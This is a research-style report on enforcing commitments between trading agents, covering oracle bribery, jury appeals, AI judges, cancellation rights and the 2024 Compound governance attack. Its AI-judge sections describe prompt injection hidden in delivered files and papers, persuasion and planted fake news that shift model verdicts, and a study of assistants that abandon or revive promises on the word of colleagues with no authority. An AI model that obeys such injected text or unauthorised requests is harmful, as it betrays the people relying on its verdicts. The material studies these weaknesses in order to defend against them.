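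Voters also can't reuse the same stake to secure an unlimited number of votes. Suppose a stake of 4 million secures two votes, each worth 2 million to an attacker. An attacker with half the stake could corrupt both, gaining 4 million and losing only 2 million. Together, the two votes need a stake of 8 million.

The gain from a false answer can also be larger than it appears. Someone who has also bet on the same event elsewhere profits on both platforms, but the oracle has data on only one of them. In the dataset trade, a false finding of delivery is worth 130 to a cheating seller, but it could be worth much more if it also protected the seller's reputation before a large order.

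### Bribery that pays only if it fails

An attacker can influence a vote without owning any stake by bribing the people who do. Suppose each voter earns 10 for voting with the majority and loses 20 for voting against it. The attacker promises to pay 31 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

| Voter's choice | If the truth wins | If the false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
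| The truth | +10 | −20 |
| The false answer, without the promise | −20 | +10 |
| The false answer, with the promise | +11 | +10 |

A voter whose vote won't change the result now does better by supporting the false answer, whether it wins or loses. If enough voters reason this way, the false answer wins and the attacker pays nothing. With 31 voters, the false answer can lose only if 15 or fewer choose it, so the attacker never owes more than 15 × 31 = 465. The attacker can lock this amount in a smart contract to make the promise credible. The promise is another conditional commitment that changes the equilibrium without breaking the oracle's rules.

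Secret ballots give little protection against bribery. In a commit-and-reveal vote, the bribery contract can wait to pay until voters reveal their choices. For an ordinary bribe, a voter can also prove their hidden vote before the reveal by giving the attacker the vote and its salt. Schuh (2026) acknowledges this in *Accord*, a proposal for a blockchain court.

The attack is riskier if some voters care about the truth or doubt that others will accept the offer, because the attacker then has to pay. Appeals to larger panels also make the attack harder. If the court penalises everyone who disagreed with the final ruling, the attacker has to extend the promise to every later panel. An independent review that slashes false votes makes the bribe more expensive still, because it must cover each voter's lost stake even when the false answer wins.

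### When checking isn't worth the effort

Honest voters also need a reason to take part, because checking the evidence takes time. Suppose an oracle divides a $120 reward among voters in proportion to their stakes, which total $4 million. A voter with a stake of $50,000 would earn $1.50. If the check takes 20 minutes and the voter values their time at $12 an hour, it costs them $4, so they don't vote. Only voters with stakes above about $133,000 would profit.

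UMA penalises holders who miss votes, which encourages them to vote but not to study the evidence. They can avoid both the penalty and the work by guessing what the majority will choose. The voter who defended betting on disputes told the Wall Street Journal that people without money at stake spent "five minutes max" on their research. An oracle can therefore appear to have enough stake when too little of it backs votes by people who checked the evidence.

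### A settlement protocol with two tiers

Liu and colleagues propose a protocol that sets both the stake and the reward for each dispute. Unchallenged answers become final, as in UMA. For challenged ones, it works as follows:

1. The protocol estimates the possible gain from a false answer, for instance from the money still riding on the market, and calculates the stake needed.
2. It announces a reward, and voters decide how much stake to commit.
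3. If they commit enough, the vote goes ahead and the market pays out as soon as the result is certain. Otherwise, the market waits for a later round.
4. The winning voters' stake stays locked for a review period. Anyone can post a deposit and appeal to a trusted second tier.
5. If the reviewers find that the vote was false, the protocol slashes the voters who supported it and uses the money to compensate the people who lost out.

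The review doesn't reverse the payout. In the March 2025 case, holders of "Yes" would still have received their money, but the voters who backed that result would have risked losing their stake to the traders who held "No".

Liu and colleagues prove that no group of voters can profit from corrupting any set of votes that the protocol allows to proceed, even if the same stake secures several of them. The protocol ensures this by assigning each voter a share of the stake needed for each vote they join, and keeping the total of those shares within what the voter could lose. They also prove that if the voters have enough stake in total, the protocol can find a reward that makes enough of them willing to take part.

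Finding the exact equilibrium is computationally hard even for one vote, so the protocol uses a simpler method. It ranks voters by their cost of checking per unit of stake and adds each one who would still profit. It then searches for the smallest reward at which this procedure attracts enough stake.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation based on 3,029 past Polymarket disputes and the stakes that UMA voters held at the time. For 24 of the markets, the voters' entire stake would have been too small to rule out a profitable attack, even if UMA slashed a corrupt majority, which it doesn't. The table shows the reward that would have been enough for 99% of the other markets.

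| Average cost of checking, per voter | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| $0.20 (with the help of AI) | About $20 |
| $1 (five minutes of work) | About $120 |
| $4 (twenty minutes of work) | About $480 |

All three amounts are below the usual $750 deposit, so the deposit lost in a dispute could pay for the vote. The checking costs are assumptions, since voting records don't show them. The rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders often have enough stake for the whole vote, so paying as little as possible tends to concentrate the decision in fewer hands. The threat of slashing makes this concentration acceptable in theory, but fewer people are left to notice an honest mistake.

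The security proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result to the second tier in time and that the reviewers there always judge correctly. With a gain of 2 million and a committed stake of 4 million, the attackers lose exactly what they gain if the reviewers catch them. If they have a 10% chance of escaping, their expected loss falls to 1.8 million, leaving an expected profit of 200,000. To remove that profit, voters would have to commit about 4.4 million. The reviewers could also take a bribe to ignore a false vote, or wrongly slash honest voters, and no amount of voters' stake prevents this.

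The guarantees also apply only to questions with a definite answer. Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) that traders disputed whether an interim agreement satisfied a market that required "permanent" peace. Reviewers can't fairly slash someone for choosing one of two reasonable readings. Polymarket publishes clarifications, and Nechepurenko found 1,549, most of which appeared after the oracle request was open but before anyone had proposed an answer. Two agents trading a dataset should settle ambiguous terms before they sign. For example, they could replace "accurate data" with "at least 95% of the rows match the public register on 1 June", which voters can check.

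### Drawn juries with appeals

An oracle can choose a small jury at random instead of letting every token holder vote. In Kleros, a court on Ethereum that has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, a juror's chance of selection is proportional to their stake. Jurors who agree with the majority earn fees and a share of the stake that the others lose. Each appeal goes to a new jury with twice as many jurors plus one.

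Schuh's Accord, published in October 2026, adapts this design to the Solana blockchain. Panels grow from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and then 31. A juror can hold only one seat on a panel, whereas one person can hold several votes on a Kleros jury. Each court chooses its own currency for deposits and can require jurors to hold certain credentials, such as a professional licence.

| System | Who decides | What corrupt voters can lose | Main dependence |
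|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | Token holders, with one vote per token | Only value, if the token's price falls | Honest large holders |
| Liu and colleagues | Voters who commit stake | Their stake, if reviewers reject the result | Honest and accurate reviewers |
| Kleros and Accord | Randomly drawn jurors | Part of their stake, if the final panel disagrees | An honest majority of stake, and a loser willing to appeal |

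Random selection of jurors makes it harder for an attacker with a large minority stake to control a verdict. In Accord, someone with a quarter of the stake has about a 16% chance of controlling a panel of 3, but only about a 0.13% chance with 31 jurors. Larger panels help an attacker who holds more than half the stake. With 60%, their chance of control rises from 65% with 3 jurors to 87% with 31. Kleros's last defence against such a majority is to split its token into two versions. Accord lacks this defence, but each court can use a different currency, so an attacker who captures one court doesn't automatically control the others.

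Larger panels also reduce honest mistakes, but only if jurors are usually right. If each juror independently has a 70% chance of being right, a panel of 3 reaches the correct verdict 78% of the time and a panel of 31 reaches it 99% of the time. If misleading evidence lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the panel of 3 is right 35% of the time and the panel of 31 only 13%.

Schuh works through a dispute over 2,000 dollars held in escrow for a freelancer. Assuming that jurors' deposits are also in dollars, each juror earns a basic fee of 5 dollars and loses 200 dollars for disagreeing with the final ruling, so a bribe must be worth at least 205 dollars to each juror. For each stage of the dispute, the table gives the minimum cost of bribing a majority of every panel so far, and what each appeal costs the victim.

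| Panel | Total cost of bribes | Victim pays up front | Net cost to the victim if this appeal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors | 410 | – | – |
| 7 jurors | 1,230 | 75 | 30 |
| 15 jurors | 2,870 | 155 | 65 |
| 31 jurors | 6,150 | 315 | 140 |

Bribing the first panel costs far less than the 2,000 at stake. The attack becomes unprofitable only if the attacker expects the victim to appeal twice. In the dataset trade, even the first bribe would cost more than the 130 that the seller could gain or lose, so the jury is safe enough for that trade. But if the same court handles an order for 5,000, the victim would have to be willing to appeal to the last panel to deter a bribe.

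The attacker can also pay the victim not to appeal. In the freelancer's case, a victim who thinks an appeal has only a 50% chance of succeeding would accept about 1,000, which would leave the attacker with about 600 after bribing the first panel. Schuh acknowledges that nothing in the design prevents this. Such a payment works best against victims who doubt that they would win or can't afford the fees, so a buyer's agent should reserve money for appeals before it signs.

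For disputes that don't need a yes-or-no verdict, Accord lets jurors vote for a number and takes the median. An escrow could then pay in proportion to the share of accurate rows. If three jurors report 90%, 92% and 10%, the seller receives 90% of the price. One corrupt juror has little influence, and a small error no longer decides who gets the entire price.

Jurors can also block a ruling by staying silent. Accord requires two thirds of a panel to reveal their votes, and by default it closes the dispute without a ruling after three attempts with new jurors. Silent jurors lose part of their stake, and the parties get their fees back. The dataset escrow therefore needs its own rule for a failed dispute. If it refunded the buyer, a buyer who had kept a copy of the data could pay jurors to withhold their votes.

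## Using AI models to judge whether a promise was kept

Token votes and juries can decide whether a dataset is accurate, but they take days and can cost more than a small contract is worth. Ordinary code is faster, but it can answer only questions that someone has reduced to a calculation, such as whether two fingerprints match or how many cells are empty. It can't tell whether a file fits a description such as "detailed records of recent sales". A language model can read the description and a sample of rows and judge within seconds whether they match. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) puts the cost of UMA's model-based service at about half a cent per question.

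### Setting up the judge

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* proposes fixing the question, the sources, the model and the prompt when the parties make the contract. With an appeal added, a judge for the dataset trade could work as follows:

1. The contract states the question, such as whether at least 95% of the rows match a public register on 1 June.
2. It lists the evidence that the judge may read and says who collects it.
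3. It names an exact version of a model and the prompt that tells the model how to apply the terms. A hash of both goes on the blockchain.
4. If the buyer complains, the model reads the evidence and answers "delivered", "not delivered" or "not enough evidence".
5. The loser can post a deposit and appeal before a deadline. Otherwise, the escrow pays according to the verdict.

Fixing the model and prompt in advance, as Ciliberto and colleagues do with their appointed expert, stops either side from changing the judge after seeing what was delivered. But Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* points out that the same judge can still give different answers, because the order of a processor's calculations can affect the output. The company EigenAI reported identical outputs in 10,000 test runs, but this requires everyone who runs or checks the model to use the same type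 of processor. Anyone who does can repeat the calculation and have the operator slashed if the outputs differ.

### How often the verdicts are right

Kota tested three models on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, a US platform for betting on events. For each question, the models received the same search results (up to ten sources) and had to answer yes or no and state their confidence.

| Method | Correct answers |
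|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

Weighted voting beat the best single model by about 12 questions. The debate did poorly, but the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers during it, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Most of the gap must therefore have existed before they saw each other's arguments. The counts don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The experiment gives no reason to hold a debate, but it doesn't show that debating caused the poor result.

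Whether the models agreed was more useful than the result of their vote. When all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. Unanimous but less confident verdicts were right 75% of the time, and split verdicts 58%. Kota suggests settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people. The confidence threshold was chosen using the same questions, so accuracy might be slightly lower on new ones.

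The models were GPT-5 Nano (the results tables call it GPT-4o), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all small or old by late 2026. Newer models would probably do better, but they can't make up for missing evidence. In one case, the ten sources listed hosts of a television programme but left out the actor in the question. All three models wrongly concluded that he hadn't hosted it. They had no way to answer "not enough evidence", and the dataset judge needs that option for cases like this.

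Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on harder cases. They gave the models web search and 259 disputed Polymarket questions, then compared the answers with UMA's final decisions. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 89.58% of the decisions, while a search version of GPT-4o had the lowest agreement, at 71.43%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each vote, but this can't guarantee that the models ignored later results they found online.

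Agreement with UMA also doesn't show that a model is accurate. In the mineral deal vote of March 2025, a model that applied the rules correctly would have counted as wrong. Another disputed market was about whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. UMA's voters decided "No", although he appeared in a dark jacket that several news outlets called a suit. A model can answer such a question consistently, but its answer can be correct only if the market's terms are clearer.

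### Why extra judges add little

If three models were each right 82% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. The majority vote of Kota's models was right only 83% of the time because they tended to be wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. On a question about cuts to a US health programme, all three models found the correct figures but answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

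Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this loss with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli's nine models came from seven model families and had to decide how two sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many similar models joined the panel, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, when independent errors would have made them almost certain. Applied to Kota's three models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.60, the formula gives about 1.4 independent judges.

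Other tests also found that AI judges share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A buyer and seller who can afford a second judge should therefore choose one from another company instead of giving the first model a new prompt.

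### Why average accuracy doesn't limit the loss

Suppose a judge is right about 98% of deliveries in a test. A seller who sends an ordinary worthless file has a 2% chance of collecting 100 and otherwise loses its deposit of 30, for an average loss of about 27. Honest delivery earns 40, so the judge seems good enough.

But the seller chooses the file, and if the model and prompt are public, the seller can test worthless files on its own copy of the judge and deliver one that passes. If each file independently has a 2% chance of passing, testing 200 gives the seller a 98% chance of finding at least one that does. If the judge's verdicts are reproducible, that file will pass again in the real dispute. The seller then collects 100, and a buyer who complains loses the price and its deposit, 130 in total.

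If one seller in a hundred uses this trick, the judge's average accuracy falls only from 98% to about 97%. But if that seller uses it in a hundred contracts, the buyers lose 13,000, whereas random errors in two of a hundred disputes would cost the injured parties at most 260. The judge's accuracy was measured only on the test cases, and an attacker can choose cases outside the test.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured a similar effect in models that forecast share prices. When the models were given a fake news article, their forecasts followed the attacker's guess. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed in the wrong direction, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point in the right one. These changes largely cancelled out, so average accuracy moved only from 48% to 52%.

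### Hidden instructions in the delivered work

A seller can hide instructions to the judge inside the file, as a merchant can in a listing before the agent signs. The best evidence comes from AI systems that review scientific papers, where the author likewise wants a favourable verdict. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, cite 18 real papers that contained hidden instructions. They added such instructions in tiny white text to 100 conference submissions and asked models to score the submissions out of 10.

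| Model | Average score, original papers | Best fixed instruction | Instruction refined with the reviewer's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |

The refined attack took at most three rounds. Asking the reviewer to look for hidden instructions helped a lot, but an attacker could partly evade this defence by wording the instructions to avoid detection. The attack works only if the software that extracts the text keeps the invisible letters. Showing the model an image of each page removes them, but this doesn't work for a dataset, which has to reach the judge as text.

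Attacks on newer models can backfire. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that larger judges often treated an injected note as a sign that the answer was bad. The accuracy of one of them, Claude Haiku, rose from 74.6% to 88.1% under attack. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, remained far more vulnerable, so the fraction of a cent an owner saves by choosing a small judge is not worth the added risk.

These results may not hold against someone who searches for a weakness. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, and combining filters did not completely stop it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) does not test attackers who know the defence or adjust to the judge's replies, so its results are a weaker guide to what a determined seller could do.

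Attackers who can edit the judge's prompt do even better than those who can only submit work. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which their advantage averaged 15 percentage points. Publishing a hash of the prompt exposes such edits.

### Submissions that please the judge

A seller can also influence the verdict without giving the judge any instructions. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven ways of persuading an AI judge, including flattery, appeals to pity and claims of authority. An ordinary, plausible explanation may be enough. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) added one while keeping the image, the question and the answer the same, and the verdicts shifted about as much as they did with deliberate persuasion.

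Tone can also change a model's verdict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* rewrote answers to sound angry without changing their content, and GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning kept only 9% of its verdicts. An honest seller who complains angrily could therefore lose a case even when the data supports them.

The simplest protection is to keep the parties' arguments away from the judge. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* describes a blockchain on which AI models reach verdicts, and the company advises developers to write the prompt themselves and avoid passing on users' text. The judge still has to read some of the dataset, but ordinary code can limit it to a random sample chosen after delivery. An instruction to the judge in one row out of 10,000 has a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 200. A seller who repeats it in 200 rows raises that chance to 98%, but code can then find the repetition more easily.

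### Planted evidence

A judge that searches the web can read a page that one of the parties wrote. a16z crypto describes a betting contract about territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. Kota did not test planted evidence, but one false page could mislead all three of Kota's models because they read the same sources.

In a forecasting experiment, Zhang and Stadie placed one invented news article among a model's sources. Of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article, 82% of those on shares and 74% of those on betting questions changed to agree with it. When the researchers asked the models whether each source was fake, they flagged 98% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine news. Systems that ran many searches were more exposed because they found the fake article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a system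 that searched once.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found the same weakness in smaller models. A fake article was equally effective whether it carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website. Both teams then tested defences against attackers who adapted to them. The table shows how often the attack reversed a forecast.

| Defence | Tested by | Without it | With it | How the attacker adapted | After adapting |
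|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove articles that a model considers fake | Zhang and Stadie | 74% | 23% | Changed one fact in a genuine article | 32% |
| Split the sources into eight parts and take the median forecast | Zhang and Stadie | 82% | 14% | Published four articles with different angles | 38% |
| Accept only common publishers | Lu and Zhang | 74% | 14% | Used false publisher names | 77% |
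| Forecast from each article separately and take the median | Lu and Zhang | 56% | 18% | Published five articles instead of one | 52% |

Some forecasts change between runs even without an attack, and the rates in the "With it" column are close to this background rate. The first two defences together worked against four articles, but sixteen altered copies of a genuine article raised the reversal rate to 18%, about twice the background rate. They also discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack.

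A judge deciding whether a deal has been signed may find many reports that contradict a false one, whereas a forecaster has no reports from after the event to check against. But a private dataset sale leaves almost no public record, so a judge who searches the web for evidence about it may find only what the seller wrote.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes paying traders according to how far their evidence moves a model's belief, on the assumption that a competent judge ignores worthless evidence. Zhang and Stadie's results cast doubt on that assumption. When they tested forecasts of share prices, a fake article moved the forecast five times as far as a genuine one, so the scheme could pay forgers more than honest traders.

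It is safer to collect the evidence separately from judging it. The contract can give the exact address of the public register, and ordinary code can look up 200 random rows there and save a signed copy of the results. If 20% of all the rows are false, the chance that 5% or fewer of the sampled rows are false is below one in a million. The model then has to judge only doubtful matches, such as two spellings of one company's name. This still depends on the register being trustworthy. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, argues that AI can filter and interpret an oracle's inputs but can't remove the need to trust them.

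### Asking until the verdict is favourable

If an AI judge's answers vary, a dishonest party can keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. In Wen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on only 64% of questions, while Qwen Max did so on 96%.

The contract should therefore return the first verdict for every later request about the same delivery, as the Airlock does. It should also record failed requests, so that a party who dislikes the verdict can't interrupt the run and start again. Each corrected file should count towards a limit on attempts.

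Recording the verdict doesn't stop a seller from privately testing files against the judge model before delivery, and publishing the model and prompt makes this easier. Keeping the prompt secret would make it harder, but then the parties couldn't inspect the judge before signing, and whoever wrote the prompt could sell it. The contract can instead publish a list of acceptable models and draw one at random after delivery, along with the sample of rows. The seller then has to prepare a file that fools most of the models on the list.

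GenLayer claims that using a varied set of models makes a successful attack much less likely. That holds only if the attack usually fails against each model. Otherwise a larger panel helps the attacker, just as a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict when each juror is usually wrong. The models may also share a weakness. Zhou and colleagues found that an instruction refined against one model could also work on another.

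### Appeals and human review

A deposit that is forfeited if an appeal fails should deter unjustified appeals without discouraging justified ones. Suppose the loser of a dispute can recover 130 on appeal, and human reviewers are right 90% of the time. A dishonest party has a 10% chance of winning, so any deposit above about 14 deters it. An honest party has a 90% chance, so it would still appeal with a deposit of up to 1,170. The usual deposit of 30 works well because it falls between these limits.

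The calculation fails if the appeal goes to more models that the same file can fool. If the file has a 74% chance of fooling them, a dishonest seller would appeal unless the deposit exceeded 370, but an honest buyer would give up if it exceeded about 46, so no deposit can deter the seller without also deterring the buyer. GenLayer sends appeals to a larger group of models, which can correct a random error but may repeat a shared one. The last appeal should therefore go to people, who should examine the delivered data and saved evidence themselves. They should reach their own view before reading the model's, because Kota cites research in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was correct.

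Sending only uncertain cases to people can miss attacks, because an attacker can make a judge confident. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, 68% of the forecasts on one set of share questions were too small to act on before the models read two fake articles that contradicted each other, and 31% were afterwards. A seller who prepares a file in advance will aim for a unanimous, confident verdict, and Kota's rule would settle such a case automatically.

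The contract should therefore also choose some cases for human review by their value and others at random. If a seller has a file that always passes the AI judge but never passes a human reviewer, a deposit of 30 deters the seller only when people check more than 46% of deliveries. With a deposit of 200, checking just over 20% is enough. Even that may cost too much for a trade worth 100, so small contracts need a limit on how many of them can rely on the same judge. For an order of 5,000, the parties can afford to have a person check every delivery before the escrow pays.

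## Cancelling or changing a commitment safely

Even a perfect judge would enforce an order that the buyer placed by mistake. Errors and thefts are final unless somebody can undo a commitment, but that person can also use the power to escape a promise, or demand payment for not using it.

### Four ways to cancel the dataset order

Suppose the buyer's agent orders sales records for the wrong country, and the owner notices before the seller starts work. If nobody can cancel, the buyer pays 100 for records that are worth nothing to it, and the seller spends 60 on them and gains 40.

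If either side can cancel alone, the buyer withdraws and neither side loses anything. But the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the 60. If another seller then offers the same data for 70, the buyer can threaten to cancel unless the first seller matches that price. The first seller will agree, because it has already spent the 60. A seller can likewise threaten a buyer who urgently needs the data and has no other source, and demand nearly 150. A cancellation fee that covers the other side's costs so far removes the buyer's threat, since switching would then cost 60 + 70 = 130. The right to cancel alone must also end at delivery, or the buyer could keep the data and take back the money.

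If cancelling requires both sides to agree, neither can cancel alone, but each can demand payment for its consent. The seller expects to earn 40 from the mistaken order and the buyer expects to lose 100, so the seller can demand almost 100 to cancel it. If the seller can't deliver and the contract has no deadline, the buyer has 130 locked up and the seller only 30, so the seller again has the stronger bargaining position.

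A third party can cancel an obviously mistaken commitment without either side's consent. If the third party can send the escrowed money anywhere, it can steal all 160. The contract should therefore let it choose only between refunding the money and continuing the deal. One side could still bribe the third party to choose in that side's favour.

| Who can cancel | Who can extort | Who can stall |
|---|---|---|
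| Nobody | Nobody, by threatening to cancel | Nobody, but mistakes are final |
| Either side | Whoever has spent less or has an alternative | Either side, by repeatedly agreeing and withdrawing |
| Both together | Whoever loses less if the deal continues | Either side, by refusing to sign |
| A third party | The third party | The third party, or a side that prolongs the dispute |

The dataset contract can combine these rules. The buyer can cancel alone for a short period before work starts. After that, both sides must agree to cancel. A deadline ends the deal if one side disappears.

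### Who can release an agent from its promise

An agent also has to recognise whether a cancellation comes from someone entitled to make it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated office chats. In a typical episode, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. The request to cancel may later come from Alice, a colleague she has appointed to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot. It may be direct, a hint, or a report that Alice has changed her mind. In other episodes, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all.

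The researchers built 1,440 episodes from eight kinds of task and reported results for the 1,080 they had not used to tune the test. They counted both the cancellations the assistant wrongly obeyed and those it wrongly ignored, because an assistant could avoid either error alone by treating every cancellation the same way. The table shows the results when the assistant had no policy on who could cancel.

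| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Dropped it, without asking Alice, after a message from someone with no authority | Acted after Alice had directly cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 8% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

The first column matters because a model that often forgets its promises will seem to obey unauthorised cancellations. Llama mostly forgot its promises, but Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol dropped the task in 89% and 83% of runs when an ordinary colleague directly told them to. Five of the six models also revived a cancelled task on a colleague's word in at least 67% of runs. A payment agent that did this would make a payment its owner had already cancelled.

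A one-paragraph policy stating that only the requester or their delegate may cancel a commitment reduced unauthorised releases by gpt-6.1-sol to 1%. The policy didn't stop smaller models from acting after a valid cancellation, because they acknowledged the cancellation and then lost track of it. Giving the agent a ledger of its promises and their current status largely solved this problem, reducing Qwen3.5-9B's rate of acting after a valid cancellation from 67% to 6%. But without the policy, agents recorded unauthorised cancellations in the ledger as valid in 42% to 85% of runs.

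The policy and ledger worked best together. Adding the ledger to the policy raised gpt-6-luna's overall accuracy from 49% to 83%. The other four models tested gained 4 to 10 points, which could be chance. All the speakers were scripted colleagues, so the study doesn't show how agents would cope with an impostor.

The person who received the promise should decide whether it can be cancelled or changed, because they have made plans around it and bear the loss if it isn't kept. Alice's manager, for example, may not know that she has invited clients to the room. A company can still let managers cancel commitments made to their staff, but it should say so in a policy that everyone can read beforehand. Deferring to rank also helps impostors, who can pose as managers. When a colleague reported that Alice had cancelled, gpt-6.1-sol checked with her in 89% of runs, but when a manager reported it,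 the model never checked.

Rank matters even less between companies. In the dataset trade, the seller owes the buyer delivery and the buyer owes the seller payment. Each can release the other from its promise but not itself, however senior the person giving the order, so cancelling the whole deal normally takes both signatures. The escrow should check those signatures against the keys named in the contract and ignore job titles in messages.

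### Upgrade keys and emergency pauses

Anyone who holds an upgrade key can replace the escrow's code, including its cancellation rules. It is safer to announce new code in advance and let existing trades finish under the old code.

An emergency pause can stop a theft, but it also stops honest payments and complaints. If the buyer has 24 hours to complain about a worthless file and that deadline keeps running during a two-day pause, the seller still gets paid. A pause should therefore suspend deadlines and end automatically. OpenZeppelin (2024) describes a revised system in which anyone can lift a pause once its time limit has passed. The revision also removed the waiting time between pauses, so limiting the length of each pause may not limit the total.

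### The attack on Compound

Many blockchain projects let token holders vote on spending and changes to the code. An organisation run this way is called a DAO, which was also the name of the fund robbed in 2016. An attacker who buys enough votes can take a DAO's money without breaking its rules.

Compound is a lending service whose voters hold a token called COMP. On 6 May 2024, an investor known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked it to put 92,000 COMP into goldCOMP, an investment scheme they ran. The proposal failed. Haig reports in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* that OpenZeppelin had spotted a new voter with about 325,000 COMP, most of it from five wallets funded through one exchange. Those tokens amounted to 81% of the quorum, the 400,000 votes in favour that a proposal needed.

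A second attempt on 15 July also failed, with 118,530 votes for and 578,660 against (Compound, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024). In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues suspect that this attempt was bait to measure how many opponents would turn out.

On 24 July, the group asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, in a third proposal, number 289. Compound's text of the proposal also gave the group immediate permission to invest the tokens. The group could vote with the invested tokens, which would have raised its share of all COMP from 6% to 11%.

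Voting ended on Sunday 28 July. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that 563,591 of the 682,191 votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Until then, the proposal had about 118,600 votes, almost exactly as many as the failed proposal had received. The final vote came eight minutes before the deadline. According to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, 633,636 votes opposed the proposal, so it passed by fewer than 50,000.

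Pahari and colleagues identify three flaws that made this possible:

- Bought tokens carried votes immediately. The attackers controlled more than 680,000 COMP through 29 wallets, twice what opponents suspected, and had borrowed 118,089 of it from Compound itself.
- Voting ended at a fixed time, so opponents couldn't respond to a last-minute surge.
- Nobody had the power to veto a proposal that had passed.

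They also blame voter apathy, saying that opposition shrank with each vote. But the totals show that opposition grew by about 55,000 over the last two votes. The surprise explains the result better than apathy does.

Compound's rules delayed the payment by two days. An hour after the vote, an opponent submitted Proposal 290, which would have taken control away from the attackers. The system would count voting power for it about 44 hours later, about three hours before the attackers could receive the new tokens. But voting would take about three days after that, so Compound would have paid out the 499,000 COMP before it ended.

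The two sides settled instead. On 29 July, Compound's head of business development offered a programme to pay 30% of the service's reserves to people who locked up COMP, provided that Humpy cancelled Proposal 289 by midnight. If Humpy refused, Compound would go ahead with Proposal 290. Humpy accepted, and The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) confirms that the $24 million transfer never happened. Humpy maintained that the plan had been a genuine investment. Even so, a large holder had won a concession by threatening a transfer, although the new programme still needed a vote.

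### Delays, vetoes and longer votes

A delay helps only if someone can act during it. Compound's two-day delay left enough time for a deal but not for another vote. Delays also hold up urgent repairs. Of the 24 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample that voted on a blockchain, nine had no delay.

A veto is more direct. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks by people who had acquired votes. Five failed, each because a trusted party vetoed the proposal or refused to carry it out. But the veto holder at the lending service Venus overruled a majority of the votes cast, and the one at Yuan Finance failed to stop a successful attack. A veto holder should therefore only be able to block proposals, not spend money or write new rules.

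After the attack, Compound gave a group of community members a veto, with an expiry date to limit abuse. The veto lapsed on 17 February 2025 before Compound renewed it, and according to Compound, it lapsed again on 11 September before the next renewal. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) then extended it to February 2030. An expiring veto needs a renewal vote well before its expiry date, because an attacker can also see when it will lapse.

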